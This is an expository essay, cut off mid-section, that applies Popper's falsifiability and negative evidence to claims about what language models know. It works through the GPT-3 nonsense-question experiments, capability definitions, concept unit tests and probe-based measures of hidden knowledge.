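# Falsifiability and negative evidence in claims about what neural networks know

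## Popper's account of conjecture and refutation

A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, whether or not anyone ever makes that observation. The term comes from the philosophy of science, but it is relevant to artificial intelligence research, where finding out what a neural network knows is a common difficulty. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers, which a training procedure has adjusted using examples. Nobody can simply look up in those numbers which facts the network knows, so people who claim that it knows a fact, or that it has or lacks a skill, support the claim with tests that the network passes or fails.

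Negative evidence is an observation that counts against a claim, such as a failed prediction or a search that found nothing. (Linguists use the phrase differently, for sentences marked as ungrammatical to a learner.) Suppose a company asks its network a thousand questions about a dangerous chemical and gets no usable answer. The company may conclude that the network does not know the chemistry, and a critic may reply that a better question would have gotten a usable answer. Whether an observation could prove either of them wrong depends on the logical form of their claim. The philosopher Karl Popper worked out this dependence for scientific theories in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), an English translation of his *Logik der Forschung* (1934).

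### Why observations do not prove a law

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, says he began trying to distinguish empirical science from pseudo-science and metaphysics in 1919, when he was a teenager in Vienna and Einstein's theory of relativity was widely discussed. He disagreed with the common view that science rests on observation while pseudo-science speculates. Einstein's theory was highly speculative and far removed from anything directly observable, whereas astrologers had a "stupendous mass" of observations in the form of horoscopes and biographies, as Popper remarked in a 1953 Cambridge lecture (Popper, 1962).

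The common view rests on induction, the step from particular observations to a general law. This step is not logically valid, since it does not follow from any number of observed white swans that all swans are white. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century. Popper argues that we cannot repair the inference by adding a "principle of induction" as a premise, because we cannot justify the principle. It is not a truth of logic, since one can deny it without contradiction. If it is instead a general truth about the world that we know from experience, we must have reached it by induction, so we need a second principle to justify it, a third to justify the second, and so on. Kant tried to escape this regress by holding that the principle is valid prior to all experience, an attempt Popper thought ingenious but unsuccessful. Popper also rejects the weaker claim that observations make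 a law probable. The statement "this law is probable" still goes beyond the observations, so it needs its own justification, and the regress starts again.

### The method, step by step

Popper's solution is to stop requiring that experience prove laws, but still judge laws by experience. Experience can refute a law, and refutation requires only ordinary deductive logic.

The procedure begins with a conjecture. How someone came to think of it is a matter for psychologists and has no bearing on its standing. One of Popper's footnotes gives the example "all planets move in circles". This sentence yields a prediction only when combined with initial conditions, which are statements about the particular case. If astronomers have recorded three positions of Mars that do not lie on a straight line, exactly one circle passes through them, so the conjecture and the records together imply that the next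 position will lie on that circle. The conjecture survives for the time being if the astronomers then find Mars there. If they find it elsewhere, at least one of the premises is false.

The inference in the unfavourable case is the *modus tollens* of classical logic. Write *t* for the theory together with the initial conditions, and *p* for the prediction:

((t → p) and not-p) → not-t

If *p* follows from *t*, and *p* is false, then *t* is false. This shows that *t* as a whole is false, but not which part of it is wrong, which is the basis for the objection that nobody tests a hypothesis on its own.

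A new conjecture then replaces the refuted one, as Kepler's elliptical orbits replaced circular ones. The new conjecture must account for the old one's failure and explain why it had worked as well as it did. Circles had worked well because the orbits are nearly circular. Popper considers the refutation itself a gain, "always a step forward that takes us nearer to the truth", because seeing a solution fail helps us understand the problem better.

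The planets also show how easily a conjecture can agree with the data. Any three positions of Mars that are not in a straight line lie on some circle, whatever path Mars follows. Three observations therefore cannot test the conjecture that Mars moves in a circle, but a fourth or later one could contradict it. Popper wants investigators to prefer testing predictions that do not follow from the currently accepted theory, and most of all those that contradict it.

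### Ravens, white ravens and the Devil

Observation can refute some kinds of statements but not others. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement, a statement about every thing of a kind. With R for "is a raven" and B for "is black", its form is ∀x (Rx → Bx), meaning that for every x, if x is a raven, then x is black. Its negation is the existential statement ∃x (Rx ∧ ¬Bx), meaning that at least one x is a raven and is not black. "There is a white raven" is also an existential statement. One white raven would prove it and refute "all ravens are black". A million black ravens would not prove that all ravens are black or refute the claim that a white one exists, because the next raven may be white.

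Laws of nature are universal, and Popper points out that they can be rewritten as denials of existence. The law of conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine". Put this way, a law resembles a prohibition, and a single working perpetual motion machine would break it. Universal and existential statements are logically symmetrical, since negating one kind gives the other. Popper traces the asymmetry in testing them to the fact that tests end in reports about particular things at particular places. Such a report can refute a universal statement or verify an existential one, but it cannot verify a universal statement or refute an existential one.

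A failed search cannot refute a claim that something exists somewhere, at some time, because nobody can search all of space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere. But if the claim is that there is a white raven in this aviary now, somebody can examine every bird and settle the matter either way. A failed search therefore refutes a claim of existence only if the claim has limits and the search has covered everything within them.

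Popper invented an extreme example of a claim that cannot be refuted. The claim is that there is a finite sequence of Latin elegiac couplets (pairs of verse lines) such that, when someone recites it in the appropriate manner at a certain time and place, the Devil immediately appears as "a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof". Every part of this is observable, and a single success would prove it. But the claim does not limit the poem's length or specify the manner, time or place, so however many recitals fail, a believer can still point to couplets that nobody has tried.

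Some of Popper's positivist friends told him that the statement about the spell was empirical and false. (The positivists were philosophers, many of them in Vienna, who held that a statement has meaning only if experience could verify it.) Popper also believed the statement was false, but he denied that any observation had shown this or could show it. He called it "metaphysical", his word for statements about the world that no observation can refute, and held that people must have other grounds for rejecting it. He could have widened his criterion to admit every statement that experience might verify, but he declined because the statement would then count as empirical and there would be no empirical reason to reject it.

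He supports the refusal with an argument from probability, aimed at Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to build a logic of induction. In Carnap's system, universal laws have probability zero in an infinite universe. "No couplets ever summon the Devil" is such a law. Its negation, that some couplets do summon him, therefore has probability one, and failed recitals can never lower it. The argument is sound against Carnap's system but has less force against the use of probability in general, because a Bayesian who starts by giving the law a probability above zero can raise it after failed recitals.

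Physicists do assert that things exist, however, and Popper discusses the example of element 72. The periodic table implied that the element existed, but all attempts to find it on that basis alone failed. Niels Bohr then deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, and searchers who knew those properties found the element, now called hafnium. Popper concludes that an existential statement is never falsifiable in isolation, but can make a theory it belongs to more testable. Likewise, a failed search is weak evidence against the claim that element 72 exists somewhere, but much stronger evidence against a theory which implies that a certain sample contains it and that a certain measurement will reveal it.

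### Falsifiable, false and easy to test

Popper defines falsifiability in terms of basic statements, the reports in which tests end. A basic statement asserts that an observable event is occurring in a particular region of space and time, as in "there is a white raven at place k". A theory is falsifiable if it divides all self-consistent basic statements, true or false, into two non-empty groups: those it contradicts, which Popper calls its potential falsifiers, and those compatible with it. Tautologies and purely existential statements are not falsifiable because they have no potential falsifiers. A self-contradictory theory is not falsifiable either, because it is incompatible with every basic statement and so does not distinguish between them.

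This definition makes falsifiability a logical relation between statements, with no reference to experiment. Falsification happens when investigators accept a basic statement that contradicts the theory. "All ravens are black" would be falsifiable even if every raven that ever lived were black. The claim about the Latin couplets is presumably false but is not falsifiable. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because it is true whatever the weather.

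A falsifiable statement can be very hard to test. "There is no raven on the far side of the Moon" was falsifiable in 1900, when nobody had the means to look. Popper requires only that a scientific statement be testable in principle. He also insists that falsifiability is not a criterion of meaning, though he was misread on this for decades. Unfalsifiable statements can be meaningful, and some have been useful to science. His own example is the speculation about atoms, which began as metaphysics.

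A determined defender can rescue almost any theory from almost any result by adding an ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis, casting doubt on the experimenter, or changing a definition. Popper cites the philosopher Hans Cornelius, who treated the melting point of lead (about 335 °C by his figure) as part of its definition. On that reading, a substance that resembled lead in all other ways but melted at another temperature would not be lead, so no experiment could refute the statement that lead melts at about 335 °C. Popper admits that nobody can tell from the wording alone whether people are using a sentence as a definition or as a hypothesis. He therefore proposes a rule that those who want to do empirical science must not adopt procedures that protect a statement against falsification. Whether a claim is open to refutation thus depends partly on its logical form, and partly on what its defenders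 are willing to count as a failure and whether they fixed this before the result came in.

### When to accept a refutation

A refutation needs an accepted basic statement, and basic statements are fallible too. Someone who reports a white raven may have seen another bird in poor light. Investigators can test the report by deducing further observations from it and testing those in turn, but this process has no natural end. According to Popper, they decide to stop at statements that are easy to check and on which they agree. He compares them to a jury, which answers a specific question of fact under rules of procedure. The judge then reasons from the verdict and the law to a judgment, but the jury's decision does not make the verdict true, and a higher court may overturn it. Popper also compares science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper when they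 seem firm enough to support the building for the time being, even though they have not reached rock.

Popper would treat a theory as falsified only if a reproducible effect contradicts it, so a few stray observations are not enough. Someone must have proposed a modest hypothesis describing the effect, and that hypothesis must have stood up to tests. His example is an experiment in which Albert Michelson looked for an influence of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. Between 1921 and 1926 Dayton Miller obtained a positive result at Mount Wilson, although he had earlier reproduced the negative one. Later tests were negative again, and physicists attributed Miller's figures to unknown sources of error.

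The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often an effect has to recur before it counts as reproducible. Popper answered that in some cases it need not recur at all. If somebody reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, and a visitor is told on arrival that they have died, the visitor can still question witnesses and examine documents. Others must be able to check the report, but that doesn't require any particular number of repetitions.

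### Claims that forbid more

Some falsifiable theories run a greater risk of refutation than others. Popper writes of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". A forecast of rain between noon and one o'clock tomorrow rules out more kinds of weather than a forecast of rain at some time this week, so it is more informative.

Popper uses sets to compare degrees of falsifiability exactly. A statement x is more falsifiable than a statement y if x has all of y's potential falsifiers and some others. Since a circle is a special case of an ellipse, every set of positions that contradicts "all planets move in ellipses" also contradicts "all planets move in circles", and many sets contradict only the claim about circles. The claim about circles is therefore more falsifiable and has greater empirical content, although it is false. If neither statement's set of potential falsifiers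 contains the other's, this method doesn't rank them. Tautologies and purely existential statements both have degree zero.

The more a prediction says, the less likely it is to come true. Popper observes that palmists and soothsayers make predictions so cautious and imprecise that they are very likely to come true, and he gives no credit for such predictions when they do.

### Corroboration

Popper called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. He wanted a term that did not suggest proof or probability. Agreement with the evidence is not enough for corroboration, because anyone can construct any number of theories that fit a given set of observations. Some agreement is also trivial, since "all swans are white" implies "if there is a swan at place k, it is white", which is true wherever there is no swan. Most places have no swan, and they agree equally well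 with "all swans are black".

The number of favourable cases is also a poor guide to how well a theory is corroborated. Popper compares "all crows are black" with the hypothesis that the charge of the electron has the value Robert Millikan measured. People have presumably seen black crows far more often than physicists have measured the charge, but he judges Millikan's hypothesis to be better corroborated because it specifies one precise value, so nearly every possible measurement would have contradicted it. Repeating the same test soon adds little corroboration, whereas success in a new field of application may add a lot. A theory can lose its positive standing when it fails a test, and it does not regain that standing if a well-tested experiment has refuted it.

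Corroboration cannot be the probability that the theory is true, and for this Popper has a short argument. If a hypothesis h₁ entails a weaker hypothesis h₂, then for any evidence e

P(h₁ | e) ≤ P(h₂ | e).

Whatever astronomers observe, "all planets move in circles" can never be more probable than "all planets move in ellipses", because the first cannot be true unless the second is. Someone who wanted high probability above all would therefore assert as little as possible, ideally only tautologies. Scientists want theories with high content, and the content that makes these theories testable also makes them improbable.

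The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had written a treatise on probability, thought it irrelevant whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence that supports it. Popper disagreed, arguing that people often make the decisive observation only because a new theory has led them to look, and that until such a prediction succeeds they have no reason to think the new theory better than the old one. He even required that a good theory succeed in some of its new predictions before it is refuted. His former student Joseph Agassi objected that this requirement was a remnant of the search for verification, and Popper granted that there might be "a whiff" of it.

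Corroboration, for Popper, is a record of how a theory has fared in past tests, and he allows no inference from that record to the outcome of the next test. People who have to act need that inference, such as an engineer who must judge whether a bridge will hold tomorrow. Later accounts of severe testing and the Bayesian theory of evidence are two attempts to supply it.

### Neural networks in outline

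Today these problems arise mostly in claims about what text-producing networks know. A neural network takes in numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic and puts out other numbers. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large network has billions of them. During training, a program feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the desired output and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

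A *language model* is a network trained on text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The *prompt* is the text that a user or developer supplies for the model to continue. There are far too many prompts to try one by one, even if they are short. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of ten tokens.

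*Sampling* is how a program turns the probabilities into text. The program draws one token at random, with more likely tokens coming up more often, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, and a tester may draw one answer or many. Developers can reduce the randomness, even to the point where the program always picks the most likely token.

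*Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Companies use it to make a model follow instructions or decline certain requests. It changes the weights, so the fine-tuned model is strictly speaking a different network from the original.

A network's *internal state* is the set of numbers, also called activations, that its layers compute between the prompt and the output. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the internal state changes from prompt to prompt and from token to token within a prompt. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record its internal state, but a customer who uses the model through a company's website normally sees only the text.

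## What kind of statement a claim of knowledge is

"The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" can mean several things. It may mean that the model answers "Paris" to at least one wording of the question, or that it does so for every wording. One wrong answer refutes the second claim but not the first. People who disagree about whether a model knows something often agree about what it answered but have different claims in mind.

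### Four logical forms

Let p stand for a prompt, q for a question, and R(p, q) for "the model answers q correctly when the prompt is p". Assume for the moment that the program always picks the most likely token, so that a prompt gets the same answer every time. Four common claims then have these forms:

| Claim | Form | What one answer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt makes the model answer correctly | ∃p R(p, q) | A correct answer proves it. Wrong answers never refute it. |
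| No prompt makes the model answer correctly | ∀p ¬R(p, q) | A correct answer refutes it. Wrong answers never prove it. |
| The model answers correctly however the question is worded | ∀p R(p, q), with p limited to wordings of q | A wrong answer refutes it. Correct answers never prove it. |
| Some prompt works for every question | ∃p ∀q R(p, q) | Neither a correct nor a wrong answer settles it. |

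The claim that some prompt works is existential, like "there is a white raven". One wrong answer is almost no evidence against it, because another prompt may still work. The claim that no prompt works is universal, and a single success refutes it. The claim that the model answers correctly however the question is worded is also universal, and a single wrong answer refutes it.

"Some prompt works for every question" mixes the two forms. Suppose a developer has a prompt that gets fifty arithmetic problems right. The prompt may still fail on the fifty-first, so the claim is unproven. If it does fail, the developer can offer another prompt, so the claim isn't refuted either. One failure would refute the claim if the developer named the prompt, and one prompt that got every question right would prove it if the developer limited the questions to a list of a hundred. Reversing the order of the quantifiers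 gives a much weaker claim, that for every question there is some prompt that works. This allows a different prompt for each question, including one that contains the answer.

Unlike Popper's claim about the Latin couplets and the Devil, "some prompt works" could in principle be falsified. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many to try. But in practice, trying just the 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens would take about 3 × 10³³ years at a billion prompts a second, so a defender of the claim can always point to prompts that nobody has tried.

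Random sampling also complicates these claims. A model usually gives every token some probability above zero, so almost any answer can occasionally follow almost any prompt. "The model can produce the right answer" is then true of nearly every model and nearly every question. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores the prompt and draws each token at random from the whole vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text that a real language model produces, but hardly anyone would say that it can do arithmetic or translate French.

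A claim about a model that samples has to state how often the model succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes a model's reasoning, sorts tasks by the probability that the model solves them. It treats success as statistically impossible below a threshold ε, and as stable ability rather than lucky guessing above a higher threshold δ. Results between the two are erratic. But the paper lets ε shrink towards zero, and no finite number of failures can show that a probability lies below every positive number. A tester needs a fixed value for ε, such as one success in a thousand attempts.

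A claim about probability, even one that gives a figure, does not strictly contradict any finite run of results. A model that succeeds half the time could fail a thousand times in a row, though the chance is negligible. Popper recognised this problem with probability statements in general and solved it by having investigators agree to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. A tester who uses such a rule should choose the cut-off for what counts as extremely improbable before looking at the model's answers.

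### Gwern's slogan

The best-known statement of this asymmetry for language models comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who experimented with OpenAI's newly released GPT-3 in 2020. One heading on his page about the model reads "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", and he wrote that "the question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." He argued that GPT-3 may fail because the prompt is badly written, has too few examples or is used with unsuitable sampling settings. He said that when people showed him failures, he had repeatedly found the fault in their prompts.

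He compares the tester to a psychologist giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to do very well by accident but can easily fail on purpose, and a child who dislikes the psychologist may not try at all. A low score from that child is weak evidence of low intelligence.

The slogan resembles the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. "This program has a bug" means that some input makes it go wrong, and "this model knows the answer" means, for Gwern, that some prompt makes it go right. Both are existential claims, which one case can prove. But Dijkstra was warning against trusting a program that has passed its tests, while Gwern was warning against dismissing a model that has failed.

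Gwern's slogan follows from how he defines knowledge. If knowing something means that some prompt gets the right answer, no practicable test can refute a claim that a model knows it. If knowing means answering correctly however the question is worded, sampling can refute the claim with one wrong answer but can't prove it. Gwern uses the first definition, which suits someone who wants to find out what a new model might be good for. It suits a hospital less well, because the hospital needs correct answers however its doctors word their questions.

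In practice he treats some failures as informative. He asks critics whether they tried several strategies, whether their settings made sense for the task and whether they looked at where the answers went wrong. These questions would be pointless if a failure could never be informative, however much effort went into the attempt. He also reports a convincing failure of his own. In a parity task, where the answer is always 0 or 1, he looked at the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two answers instead of sampling from them. They stayed almost exactly even however many worked examples he added. If the model had begun to learn the task, it would have given the right answer a higher probability, even if its sampled answers were often wrong. This does not prove that no prompt works, but it is better evidence than a handful of wrong answers because the probabilities would have revealed a much smaller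 degree of success.

### Nonsense questions put to GPT-3

People easily confuse these claims, as an argument about nonsense questions shows. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker questioned GPT-3 using a prompt made of sample questions and answers. The model did well on simple facts, but it also produced the answers that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but did not quite know how to say that a question was nonsense.

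His results refuted the claim that GPT-3 points out nonsense whatever the prompt, but not the claim that some prompt would make it do so. His conclusion about what the model knows how to say went further than his evidence if he meant it to cover every prompt.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then changed the prompt to describe a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he included two examples of nonsense questions. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 now replied "yo be real". This refuted the claim that no prompt makes GPT-3 reject a nonsense question, but a prompt that told the model to say "yo be real" to everything would have refuted it too. To show that the model recognises nonsense, one must also show that it still answers sensible questions.

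Arram Sabeti, in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), did this with a longer prompt that contained more examples of both kinds. He set the program to pick the most likely token every time. This setting matters because, with Cammarata's prompt, "yo" was the most likely first word of the model's reply to the question about bonks, but its probability was only about 36 per cent, so random sampling would have produced something else most of the time.

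By Sabeti's count, GPT-3 identified 29 of 36 sensible questions and 14 of 15 nonsense ones, missing only how to calculate the volume of a square. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions were on ones nobody could be expected to answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. The count leaves out another mistake, GPT-3's initial rejection of the question of how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both examples in his prompt that began with "how" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, asked again, and counted the new answer. Changing the prompt was fair if he was testing whether some prompt works, but if he was claiming that his original prompt works, the first answer had already refuted that claim.

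He also rewrote the nonsense questions in his prompt as sensible ones. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight he tried, including why Hawaii has so many rainbows and where people learn to play the piano. These questions were not in his count of 36 either. The rejections suggest that the model was partly responding to how similar a question was to the examples.

In 2022 a LessWrong user called rictic revived the idea with a shorter prompt, which Willison reproduced in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. The prompt told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had actually happened. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the model was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and predicted that it would reject unusual questions that were clearly meaningful (Davis 2022). He thought "yo be real" was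 a natural reply to a question nobody could be expected to answer, so he added "I don't know" as a third permitted reply, along with three examples.

GPT-3 did as Davis predicted. It replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also answered that it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis reported every question he ran with the prompt. He judged the model better than chance but certainly not reliable, and noted that his sample was very small.

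His rejected questions refuted the claim that GPT-3, with his prompt, says "yo be real" only to nonsense. He also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording, and GPT-3 again rejected the ones it had rejected before, which refuted the same claim about rictic's prompt. He did not refute the claim that some other prompt would separate sense from nonsense perfectly, and trying one or two more prompts could not have refuted it. He also did not contradict Sabeti's conclusion that such prompts "work surprisingly well", since nobody had said how many mistakes would count as failure. By 2022 OpenAI was offering several models under the name GPT-3, so the 2020 and 2022 tests may not concern the same network.

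### Competence, performance and trying

Gwern's defence of the model depends on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired has not forgotten the grammar. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to machine learning with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may misjudge some vases in poor light without losing that ability.

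The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, but it can make a claim of competence impossible to refute. If a tester may blame any failure on performance, no failure counts against competence. A test can refute the claim only if the definition of competence specifies which conditions excuse a failure.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin use the name "orthodox analysis" for a view they think most people who work on machine learning implicitly hold. On this view, a model can do a task if there are background conditions under which it does the task reliably across a range of questions. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The orthodox analysis thus has the same mixed form as "some prompt works for every question", but it requires reliable success instead of success on every question.

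One objection is that a model may meet this standard by coincidence. Suppose Kevin has been sorting the vases by their condition, and all the forgeries happen to be in bad condition. He sorts every vase correctly without being able to detect forgeries. Or suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The reply "57" is correct but is not evidence that the model can add.

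Their own definition adds a condition: a model is able to do a task if, in some background conditions, it reliably succeeds *when it tries*. In their sense, a model "tries" to add when its output is best explained as directed at adding. They do not claim that it has intentions. In the behavioural test they propose, the output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant, such as replacing "what is 23 + 34?" with "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model told to output 57 fails this test because it keeps replying "57" when the numbers change.

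The same reasoning applies to the nonsense questions. In Sabeti's experiment, GPT-3's reply changed depending on whether a question began with "how", which has nothing to do with whether the question makes sense. Davis's unusual but sensible questions also made it possible to tell whether the model was detecting nonsense or oddity, two explanations that predict the same replies to most questions.

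Harding and Sharadin propose that testers generate many questions, put them to the model under several sets of background conditions, discard outputs that do not count as attempts, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Discarding outputs is risky because a defender could call every failure a non-attempt, so that no evidence could count against the claim. To reduce this risk, they require testers to register in advance how they will identify attempts. They also warn against drawing conclusions about ability when only a narrow range of outputs remains.

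In the last step of the procedure, the tester concludes that the model lacks the ability if no set of background conditions gives reliable success. This step still has a weakness, because a tester can try only several sets, as the procedure allows, and all of them may lack a better prompt. A positive verdict therefore rests on observed success, whereas a negative verdict holds only for the conditions tested unless the tester has reason to think that others would do no better.

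They also point out that people have to decide what they mean by "the model". They use the term for the central function that turns tokens into scores for the next token, and treat everything around it as background. If a filter blocked every harmful text before the user could see it, the model behind the filter would still be able to write such texts, but a company could truthfully say that its filtered product cannot produce them.

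### Tests for having a concept

Another way to make a claim of knowledge refutable is to list what must be true if it holds, then test each item. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, do this for the claim that a network has a concept. They take their requirements from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and are causes of what a thinker does.

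Their networks classified artificial images into 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. This gave the researchers simple concepts, such as "horizontal", and composite ones built from them. They tested five networks in four ways:

- Changing a relevant feature of the image should change the label as the definition requires.
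- A single procedure should find the same simple concept in every image that has it, including images from classes that were not used to set up the procedure.
- Removing one simple concept from the network's internal state should leave the others intact.
- Removing a concept should ruin the classifications that depend on it and leave the rest unharmed.

The networks did well on the first three tests but not on the fourth, so the evidence that these internal concepts cause the network's behaviour remained incomplete. Lovering and Pavlick call their tests "necessary but alone insufficient", meaning that a network that has the concept in Fodor's sense must pass them all, but passing them all would not prove that it has the concept. A failed test can therefore refute the claim that a network has a concept, unlike the claim that some prompt works, which a failed prompt cannot refute.

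A failed test does not automatically count against the network. Lovering and Pavlick's tests apply to the whole system, including the tools that find and remove concepts, and they accept that the same internal state might pass with better tools. Their removal method erased only information that a linear classifier can use. A failed test therefore shows that the claim about the network is false, that the tools don't work, or both.

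Lovering and Pavlick also asked 150 people to classify the same images. The majority label matched the official one only 63 per cent of the time, largely because people found it hard to distinguish clean outlines from fuzzy ones. The researchers did not infer that people lack the concepts. The distinction between competence and performance applies here too, because someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat.

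### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Factual knowledge looks simpler than a concept, but the usual test, in which a tester asks a question and marks one answer, has the problems already described. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a definition based on ranking instead. They collect correct and plausible but incorrect answers to a question, and use some method to score each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

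K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. If K equals 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact by that scoring method. A single misranked pair is enough to refute a claim of perfect knowledge.

They use two kinds of scoring method. *External* methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. They tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their *internal* method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. They say that a model has hidden knowledge when an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

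One of their examples is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. They paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four incorrect ones, such as "BMW", for a total of eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of about 76 per cent. The probability of generation ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the adjusted probability two, and the probability of saying "True" five. The probe ranked all eight correctly. In 1,000 attempts, the model produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

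The main study used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who is married to a person, who manufactures a product, which record label an artist is on, and who wrote a book. Three models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights, answered each question 1,000 times by sampling and once by always taking the most likely token. Another language model graded the answers. If a model did not produce the reference answer, the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

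The probe scored higher than every external method for all three models and all four subjects. On average, its score was 40 per cent higher than the best external method's, and the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56 per cent of the questions. Yet for 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate when the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 per cent under a stricter count, which also required that no other correct answer had come up and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

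How much these models appear to know depends on which claim one tests. They answered about 21 per cent of the questions correctly when the program always took the most likely token, and produced at least one correct answer in 1,000 samples for about 44 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the larger figure may include lucky guesses, because the models often could not pick out the correct answer after producing it. In the 9 per cent of cases, a tester who saw only the 1,000 samples might conclude that the model did not know the answer, although it has perfect knowledge according to the probe's ranking. Gwern's standard leaves these cases open, because all the samples for a question came from one prompt and another prompt might have produced the answer.

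The finding of hidden knowledge is a mixed claim, since it says that some internal method beats every external method. One good probe is enough for the internal part. The researchers tried three external methods, and a fourth that does as well as the probe would refute the claim for these models. This is a real possibility, because the choice of external method already makes a large difference. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking it whether an answer was true worked much better than the other two methods. A critic may also object that the probe could have learned to recognise correct answers during its training instead of reading what the model knew.

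The study is narrower than the definition in other ways. It used one wording per question to save computing, while the definition averages over wordings. It did not check related facts, such as whether a model that names Paris as the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. A single marking error can also make perfect knowledge look imperfect, or the reverse.

### Making a vague claim refutable

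The claim "GPT-3 can't tell sense from nonsense" started an argument that more examples could not settle, because nobody had said which examples would settle it. Anyone making a similar claim about a current model can state it so that a test could refute it. The numbers below are only illustrative.

The tester first names the exact version of the model, since companies often revise models without renaming them, and says whether any filters or added instructions are in place. The tester then writes twenty prompts, improves them on a separate set of practice questions, and fixes the sampling settings, which can determine the result. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that a program that always takes the most likely token may give the same wrong answer forever, even when sampling several answers and choosing the best would almost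 always give the right one.

Next, people who have not seen the prompts write 100 nonsense questions and 100 sensible ones, making half of the sensible ones as unusual as Davis's. The model gets one attempt at each question with each prompt. To pass with a given prompt, it must correctly classify at least 90 questions in each group. Both groups are needed because a model that called everything nonsense would get a perfect score on the nonsense questions. A model guessing at random would have less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of reaching 90 in either group.

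The vague claim now becomes: "This version of the model, with these settings, does not pass with any of these twenty prompts." One pass would refute it and twenty failures would prove it, just as checking every bird in an aviary settles whether one is a white raven. Someone who believes the model can recognise nonsense may instead claim that it will pass with prompt 7, which a score of 89 in either group would refute.

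Limiting the claims to a set of twenty prompts makes "no prompt works" weaker, because a sceptic who shows that none of the twenty works has not ruled out other prompts. The same limit makes "some prompt works" stronger, because testing all twenty can now prove it false. If that happens, its defender can still say that a twenty-first prompt would have worked, but must then write that prompt and test it on new questions.

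## Why a failed test does not by itself show ignorance

One wrong answer refutes the claim that a model answers a question correctly however it is worded. But a tester who treats an answer as a refutation assumes that it was wrong, that the question had a right answer, and that the wording gave the model a fair chance. A defender of the model can dispute any of these assumptions, sometimes rightly.

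### The Duhem-Quine objection

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment tests a physical hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction out of a hypothesis, physicists also need auxiliary assumptions, which are other things that must hold for the test to have the predicted result. They assume, for instance, that the thermometer works and that nothing outside the laboratory disturbs the apparatus. Write K for the claim under test, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and P for the prediction:

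(K ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → P

If P turns out false, what follows is only

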